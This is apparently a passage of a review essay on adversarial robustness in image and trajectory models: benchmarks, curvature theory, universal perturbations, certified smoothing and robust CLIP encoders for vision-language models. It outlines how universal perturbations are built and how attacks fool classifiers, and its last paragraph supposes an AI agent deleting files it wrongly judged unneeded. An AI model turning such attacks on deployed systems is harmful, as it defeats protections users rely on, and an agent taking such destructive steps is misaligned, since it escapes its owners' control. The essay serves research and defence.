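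Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. On its list for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, CURE ranks 87th of 99 entries, with 38.50% robust accuracy. The list calls the model a ResNet-18, but the figures are for the WideResNet. The top entry, a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 73.71%. Another model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design lowers this to 73.10%.

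CURE's speed is no longer a reason to prefer it either. Three leaderboard entries labeled as fast adversarial training score between 43.2% and 44.8%. Moosavi-Dezfooli's best entry, from a 2021 paper with Rahul Rade, uses a form of adversarial training and scores 62.83%.

The leaderboard compares whole training recipes, including network size and amount of data, so a low rank doesn't refute the curvature explanation. A related method, from the 2019 paper *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, co-written by Alhussein Fawzi, did much better than CURE. Its entry is at 52.84%, above Mądry's 44.04%, though the two networks have different architectures, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

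### Distances or a common threshold

FAB builds on DeepFool's geometric idea, so the leaderboard depends partly on the same line of work that produced CURE. But AutoAttack checks only whether each perturbation FAB finds is within the budget, then discards its length.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that measuring robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget loses information. They trained networks with and without pooling layers, which summarize small patches of an image. Every version had a robust accuracy of zero at the usual budget of 8/255, but the median ℓ2 distance that SuperDeepFool found for a ResNet-18 was about 30% larger with max-pooling (0.21) than without pooling (0.16).

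The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. At 2/255, AutoAttack easily separates the same two networks (1.1% against 17.2%). The problem is relying on one badly chosen ε, and testing several values would also solve it, though with more computation. Distances can also mislead. DeepFool's medians for the two networks were 0.40 and 0.90, which makes the effect of pooling look far larger than it does with a more accurate attack.

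The argument for a single threshold is that it lets researchers compare defences. Before RobustBench, researchers often tested their own defences with different attacks and settings. Croce and his co-authors set limits on perturbation size within which the correct label should stay the same, and anyone can lower a published score by finding a perturbation within those limits that causes an error. They also exclude some defences that tend to block standard attacks without making the network more robust, such as those that add randomness. They accept that resisting small perturbations is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

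SuperDeepFool can also speed up the fixed-budget test. AutoAttack++ replaces AutoAttack's slowest component, one of the two versions of PGD, with SuperDeepFool. On six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack++ needed 1.3 to 2.9 times fewer gradient computations than AutoAttack. It matched or beat AutoAttack on five models but was weaker on the sixth, leaving 68.4% robust accuracy instead of 67.6%.

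On two models, robust accuracy was about four points lower under AutoAttack++ than under AutoAttack. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that SuperDeepFool and the attack it replaces fool almost the same images. A safer variant runs SuperDeepFool first, then runs all four original attacks on the images that SuperDeepFool failed to fool. It is up to twice as fast as AutoAttack, and the extra attack cannot make the test weaker.

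### Training on minimal perturbations

PGD training uses perturbations that raise the loss as much as possible within a fixed size limit. Minimum-norm attacks instead produce training examples that lie just across the decision boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and his co-authors trained a WideResNet on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, then on examples generated by SuperDeepFool for another 60. They compared it with a published network trained on examples from DDN, another minimum-norm attack.

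The network trained on SuperDeepFool's adversarial examples was more accurate on unperturbed images than the one trained on DDN's, at 90.8% against 89.0%. Its median distance to the boundary, measured with SuperDeepFool, was also larger, at 1.01 against 0.73. The distance was clearly larger under three of the four other attacks too, but the median was the same under FMN. Curvature, measured as the norm of the Hessian divided by that of the gradient, was 74 for a standard network, 4.3 after training on DDN's examples and 1.7 after training on SuperDeepFool's.

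Under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the new network scored 68.1% and the other 67.5%, a negligible difference on 1,000 images. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the new network scored 38.1% and the other 29.6%, although both had trained on ℓ2 perturbations. The comparison involves only one network of each kind, from different research groups, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the attack used in training.

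### Rival explanations

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, so that tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that making the loss more linear improves robustness, which seems to be the opposite view, but their theorem is consistent with both ideas. A linear function with a steep gradient is fragile, and curvature can make it more fragile. But excessive linearity can't fully explain why standard networks are vulnerable, because one-step attacks would then work about as well as PGD.

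Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation in a 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed training images until a network gave them a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on those images with the wrong labels. The new network still classified ordinary test images far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help predict the class, even though people don't notice them. Curvature alone doesn't explain this result, because it affects the distance to the boundary, while these patterns explain why a network would place a boundary there.

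In *Hold me tight!* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard measured the distance from images to the decision boundary in separate sets of directions. The boundary was close in directions that help distinguish the classes in the training data, and much farther away in others. On this view, the data determine the directions in which the boundary is close, and the training method affects its distance in those directions.

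In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained against a one-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to PGD, a multi-step attack, while still resisting the attack it trains on. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found in 2021 that this also happens with a one-step version of DeepFool. When the fast gradient sign method is used, a new decision boundary appears along the direction of the attack, so a small perturbation can fool the network where a larger one fails. They found no such boundary with DeepFool, whose perturbations instead become too short to work.

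Both failures require a strongly nonlinear network. In a linear network, a larger step in the same direction could not undo a successful attack, and a single DeepFool step would always reach the boundary. Low curvature would therefore prevent both failures, as the curvature explanation predicts. But Ortiz-Jiménez and other colleagues showed in 2023 that adding certain easily learned patterns to the training images can trigger catastrophic overfitting at budgets where it doesn't normally occur.

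Recent work supports the link between low curvature and robustness but doesn't show that low curvature is enough to make a network robust. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), ResNet-18 networks trained with a new loss had smaller top eigenvalues and were more robust. The paper attributes the robustness to the flatter loss surface, but the new loss may have changed other things too. The pooling experiment doesn't isolate the effect of curvature either, because max-pooling reduced both the curvature and the gradient.

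Opazo's *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) gives the clearest recent argument that low curvature is not sufficient for robustness. He studied a measure of flatness, based on a network's last layer, that others had used to certify robustness. The certificate ignored the gradient on the grounds that training had already minimized the average loss. But the gradients for individual images can be large even when their average is zero, and in one case the certificate underestimated the rise in the loss by a factor of more than 210. Opazo also showed that some changes to the weights can make the flatness measure arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. The 2018 theorem avoids the first error because it includes g, but a low value of ν alone does not guarantee anything about the distance to the boundary.

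## Evidence about models in use

Of Moosavi-Dezfooli's results, universal perturbations have the clearest bearing on systems in use. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can prepare in advance and add to any image. This would suit an attacker better than DeepFool or PGD, which compute a new perturbation for every image and need access to the network's gradients each time.

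### One pattern for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the pattern, v, out of minimal perturbations for individual images. They start with v = 0 and go through a set of sample images. If adding v to an image doesn't already change the network's answer, they run DeepFool from the perturbed image to find the smallest extra change that crosses the boundary, and add that change to v. Whenever v exceeds a size limit, they replace it with the nearest pattern within the limit. They repeat this until v fools a large enough share of the set.

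In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and his coauthors computed patterns for six ImageNet classifiers from 10,000 training images, then tested the patterns on 50,000 other images. The patterns changed each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of about 0 to 255, slightly more than the limit of 8 used to test CURE. The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes.

| Network used to compute the pattern | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
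|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The last column matters most for security, because an attacker may not have access to the target network. A pattern computed on VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on every other network tested. The attacker also doesn't need much data. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

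They also computed patterns whose ℓ2 norm was limited to about 4% of the average image's, and these fooled the six networks on 82% to 90% of images. This limit is roughly 15 times the length of DeepFool's average perturbation for CaffeNet, so a pattern that works on most images has to be much larger than one made for a single image. It is still far more effective than a random pattern of the same length, which fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images.

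Retraining helped little. After VGG-F had trained on images perturbed with ten different patterns, a newly computed pattern still fooled it on 76.2% of images. After a second round of retraining, the rate was 80.0%.

All six networks date from 2015 or earlier and had standard training, so these rates don't apply to current models. The attacker must also be able to change exact pixel values, which is easy with an uploaded file and much harder with a camera pointed at a street.

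### Why one pattern works

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the directions CaffeNet's boundary faces near different images are far from random. If they were random, no single short pattern could cross the boundary for most images. The researchers collected the normals to the boundary near many images and took the 100 directions that best summarized them. A random pattern made only from those 100 directions fooled the network on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a fully random pattern of the same length.

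That still falls well short of the 85% that the computed pattern achieved. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) attribute the gap to curvature. If the boundary curves towards many images in the same directions, adding one short pattern along those directions can push most of them across it.

Their theorem takes the distance from every image to the boundary to be 1. It assumes a set of m independent directions in which the boundary curves towards almost every image by at least an amount κ, and a quadratic approximation that holds far enough out to cover the perturbation. Some universal perturbation v then satisfies

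‖v‖ ≤ (1/κ) √(2 log(2/δ) / m) + 1/√κ

and fools the classifier on at least a share 1 − δ − β of images, where β allows for combinations of the m directions that lack the required curvature. For example, with κ = 0.25, m = 100 and δ = 0.1, a pattern about three times as long as the distance to the boundary is enough for 90% of images, less β. Random noise would have to be longer by a factor of around √d, where d is the number of dimensions, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

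The assumptions also limit how short the guaranteed pattern can be. If κ were above 0.5, the boundary would curve so tightly that its far side would be closer to the image than the supposed nearest point. The bound therefore never falls below about 1.4 times the distance. CaffeNet's pattern was much longer, at 15 times the average distance. CaffeNet's boundary may curve less than the one in the example, and the algorithm doesn't look for the shortest pattern.

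To test the theory, they used 100 CIFAR-10 images to find the directions in which a LeNet's boundary curved most strongly towards the images on average. The boundary was still positively curved in these directions on new images. Random patterns made from these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, about as many as patterns from the original algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 sample images. Patterns of the same length made from the normals alone fooled it less often. This is good evidence for the explanation, and it doesn't depend on the disputed curvature formula, since a fooling rate is a simple count. It also suggests that retraining failed because the set contains many different patterns, and a network that learns to resist ten of them remains vulnerable to the others.

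This finding and the mostly negative mean curvature that Paiton and colleagues measured in 2026 can both be right, because a boundary can curve towards an image in a few directions and away from it in most. For example, if 50 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,071 boundary directions had a curvature of 1 and the others had −0.05, the mean would be about −0.03. The two groups also chose directions differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group chose directions shared by many images because they had high positive curvature, and found random directions nearly flat. Paiton's group chose directions separately for each image, according to how close the boundary was. Measuring curvature in the shared directions of a more recent network, with the newer formula, would directly test whether both results hold.

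### Predicting where people will walk

Moosavi-Dezfooli has also worked on neural networks that use pedestrians' recent positions to predict where they will go, a task self-driving cars need to perform. In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) tested whether small errors in those positions could make a network predict that two people would collide. The researchers could move each past position of one pedestrian by up to 20 cm, and they counted a predicted gap of less than 20 cm as a collision.

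Their attack raised the share of scenes with a predicted collision from 7.8% to 89.8% for one model, with an average shift of only 3.1 cm. For the least affected of the six models, the share rose from 16.3% to 59.1%. A rule-based model that keeps people apart stayed at or below 1.3% when given perturbations computed for the neural networks, although rule-based models forecast less accurately.

Training a model called D-Pool on attacked examples cut its rate of predicted collisions from 37.3% to 14.7% under attack, and from 7.3% to 6.5% without an attack. The average error in the final predicted position rose slightly, from 1.23 to 1.28 metres.

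These collisions occur in forecasts, not on the road, and an attacker would have to tamper with the car's tracking data to cause them. Ordinary errors are far less harmful. Random noise of about 20 cm per position raised D-Pool's collision rate only to 17.6%, while the attack raised it to 88.0% with an average shift of 4.2 cm.

A defence that stops one attack may fail against a better one. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, therefore looked for a guarantee, using a technique called randomized smoothing. They make 100 copies of a pedestrian's track, add random noise with standard deviation σ to each, run the predictor on them, and take the median of each predicted coordinate. If an attacker changes the track by an ℓ2 norm of at most R, each median stays between two percentiles of the predictions made from the noisy copies of the original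 track. The ratio R/σ determines which percentiles. When R equals σ, they are the 16th and 84th. With twice as much noise, they are the 31st and 69th, so the range is usually narrower, but the extra noise makes the forecast less accurate.

With R = 0.1 metres, smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly. The final-position error of EqMotion, the most accurate of the three models, rose from 1.12 to 1.14 metres. But the guaranteed worst case was 2.07 metres. In 57% of scenes, another pedestrian was inside the region where the prediction might fall, so a car that avoided every such region would often have no clear path.

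The guarantee also covers only small changes. R limits the total change across the track, so an attacker who spreads it evenly over nine positions can move each by only 3.3 cm. Saadatnejad and colleagues cite average errors of more than 20 cm per position for leading methods of locating pedestrians. By the same measure as R, such errors over nine positions amount to at least 0.6 metres, six times the certified limit. The theorem also concerns exact percentiles, whereas 100 samples give only estimates of them.

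### Robust image encoders

CLIP is a widely used model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture of a dog has an embedding close to that of the words "a photo of a dog". It can sort images into classes it wasn't specifically trained on by comparing each image with a description of every class. CLIP has almost no resistance to adversarial perturbations. In tests by Khodabandeh and colleagues, changes of 1/255 per pixel value, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, cut its average accuracy on 13 datasets from 64.0% to zero.

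Their method, LORE, fine-tunes the image encoder without labels. Training reduces the largest distance that a perturbation can put between an image's new embedding and the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. An earlier method, FARE, does only this, and may lose much of what the encoder knew. LORE adds a constraint on clean images:

‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ ‖φ₀(x)‖²

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the new one, and ρ sets how far clean embeddings may drift. A small second network sets the weight of the constraint for each image. The constraint also keeps an image's cosine similarity to any text from changing by more than 2√ρ. For ρ = 0.1, this bound is 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is too loose to guarantee that the image keeps its label.

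The figures below are average accuracies over the 13 datasets. The fraction after each method's name is the ε used in training.

| Encoder | No perturbation | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LORE, 1/255 | 60.5% | 38.7% | 3.0% |
| LORE, 2/255 | 57.0% | 42.5% | 10.8% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 44.7% | 37.2% | 18.2% |
| LORE, 4/255 | 50.2% | 42.2% | 22.5% |

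LORE beats FARE on both measures, but its strongest version still loses nearly 14 percentage points of ordinary accuracy and fails on more than three-quarters of images at 4/255. Khodabandeh and his co-authors used two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the full suite might lower robust accuracy further.

The averages also hide a failure in medical imaging, which Moosavi-Dezfooli named as his main worry in 2017. In the PCAM dataset, the task is to tell whether a patch of tissue contains cancer. The original CLIP got 62.3% right. The strongest LORE encoder got 50.0%, which is no better than guessing between the two answers, so it is useless on this test. It still got 48.4% under attack at 4/255, apparently because it resembles the classifier that calls everything a cat, whose answer is hard to change because it hardly depends on the image. PCAM alone contributes 3.7 of the 22.5 points in the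 table's last row.

### The dispute over realistic threats

The main criticism of this line of research is that real attackers and accidents seldom keep to small changes in a chosen norm. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, cover part of it or take another photograph. Justin Gilmer and colleagues made an early version of this criticism in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security purposes should describe at least one convincing situation in which those rules apply. They accepted work on hypothetical future threats but preferred real-world situations.

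Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concede that the ℓ2 threat model "may not seem particularly realistic" for images. They defend it as a basic case that researchers can analyse mathematically and by experiment, and point out that it remains unsolved. They also value minimal perturbations outside security, as a way to study what networks learn.

This is a good defence of the geometry, because Gilmer's demand applies to research with a security purpose, and measuring boundary curvature doesn't need an attacker to justify it. It is a weaker defence of the security claims that often accompany the geometry. For example, "Universal adversarial perturbations" (2017) says that adversaries could exploit these perturbations fairly easily in the real world, but its experiments add them to image files. A network that fails under tiny changes is unsafe against an attacker who can edit its input freely.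 Withstanding tiny changes is much weaker evidence of safety, because the same attacker can make larger ones.

Some of Moosavi-Dezfooli's own applied work comes closer to what the critics want. The 2026 paper on unequal query costs could apply to a service that watches for abuse. An earlier project, *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021), does not use a norm and changes the shape of the road instead. The researchers added bends, double bends and ripples to road maps from Pittsburgh and Miami, and slowed the vehicle wherever its recorded speed would have been unsafe on the new curve.

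Three leading models had predicted that a vehicle would leave the road in at most 2% of the original scenes. After the researchers searched for the worst change to each scene, the rates rose to 63%, 66% and 82%. A simple rule-based model that follows the lane never predicted that a vehicle would leave the road, which is evidence that the altered roads were drivable. The researchers then searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar roads and found real places where a model failed. They picked those places because they resembled known failures, so the search shows that such failures exist but doesn't measure how common they are. Fine-tuning on the altered scenes reduced off-road predictions by about 30% without reducing accuracy on the original data.

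This is the most persuasive of the applied results, because a car could meet such a road without any attacker. But it draws little on the theory of decision boundaries. The method still searches for a worst case, using a description of what roads can look like instead of a norm.

There is only partial evidence on whether distance to the boundary also predicts accidental failures. Because of the factor of √d, a network can have a very close boundary and still cope with random noise, such as grain in a photograph. The formula doesn't cover fog, blur or unfamiliar roads, which are not random noise. Khodabandeh and colleagues tested LORE on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with common kinds of corruption. It held up much better than FARE, and beat the original CLIP on some corruptions, such as JPEG compression. That suggests some overlap between adversarial robustness and robustness to common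 corruptions, but the test compared training methods, so it cannot show that distance predicts which images will fail.

### Language models

These measures don't transfer easily to text. A pixel value can change by a tiny amount but a word can't, so there is no obvious ℓ2 distance between two sentences. Language models convert words into embeddings, which can change slightly, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suggest using minimal perturbations of these embeddings to study a model's geometry. They offer this as an idea and say that academic curiosity was the main motive. A perturbed embedding may not correspond to any text a user could type. The decision boundary is also harder to define, since a chatbot's reply isn't one label from a short list. One can define a boundary between two candidates for the next word, but crossing it may change only the phrasing.

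Perturbed images can reach a language model more directly, through the CLIP-like encoders in models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about pictures. A robust encoder like LORE's could protect these models from such images, though the accuracies above are for image classification, not for the answers the models would write.

Many failures of language models involve no perturbation. A model working as an agent may delete files because it wrongly concludes, from ordinary input, that nobody needs them. Such a model could still get a perfect score on a test that makes small changes to its inputs.
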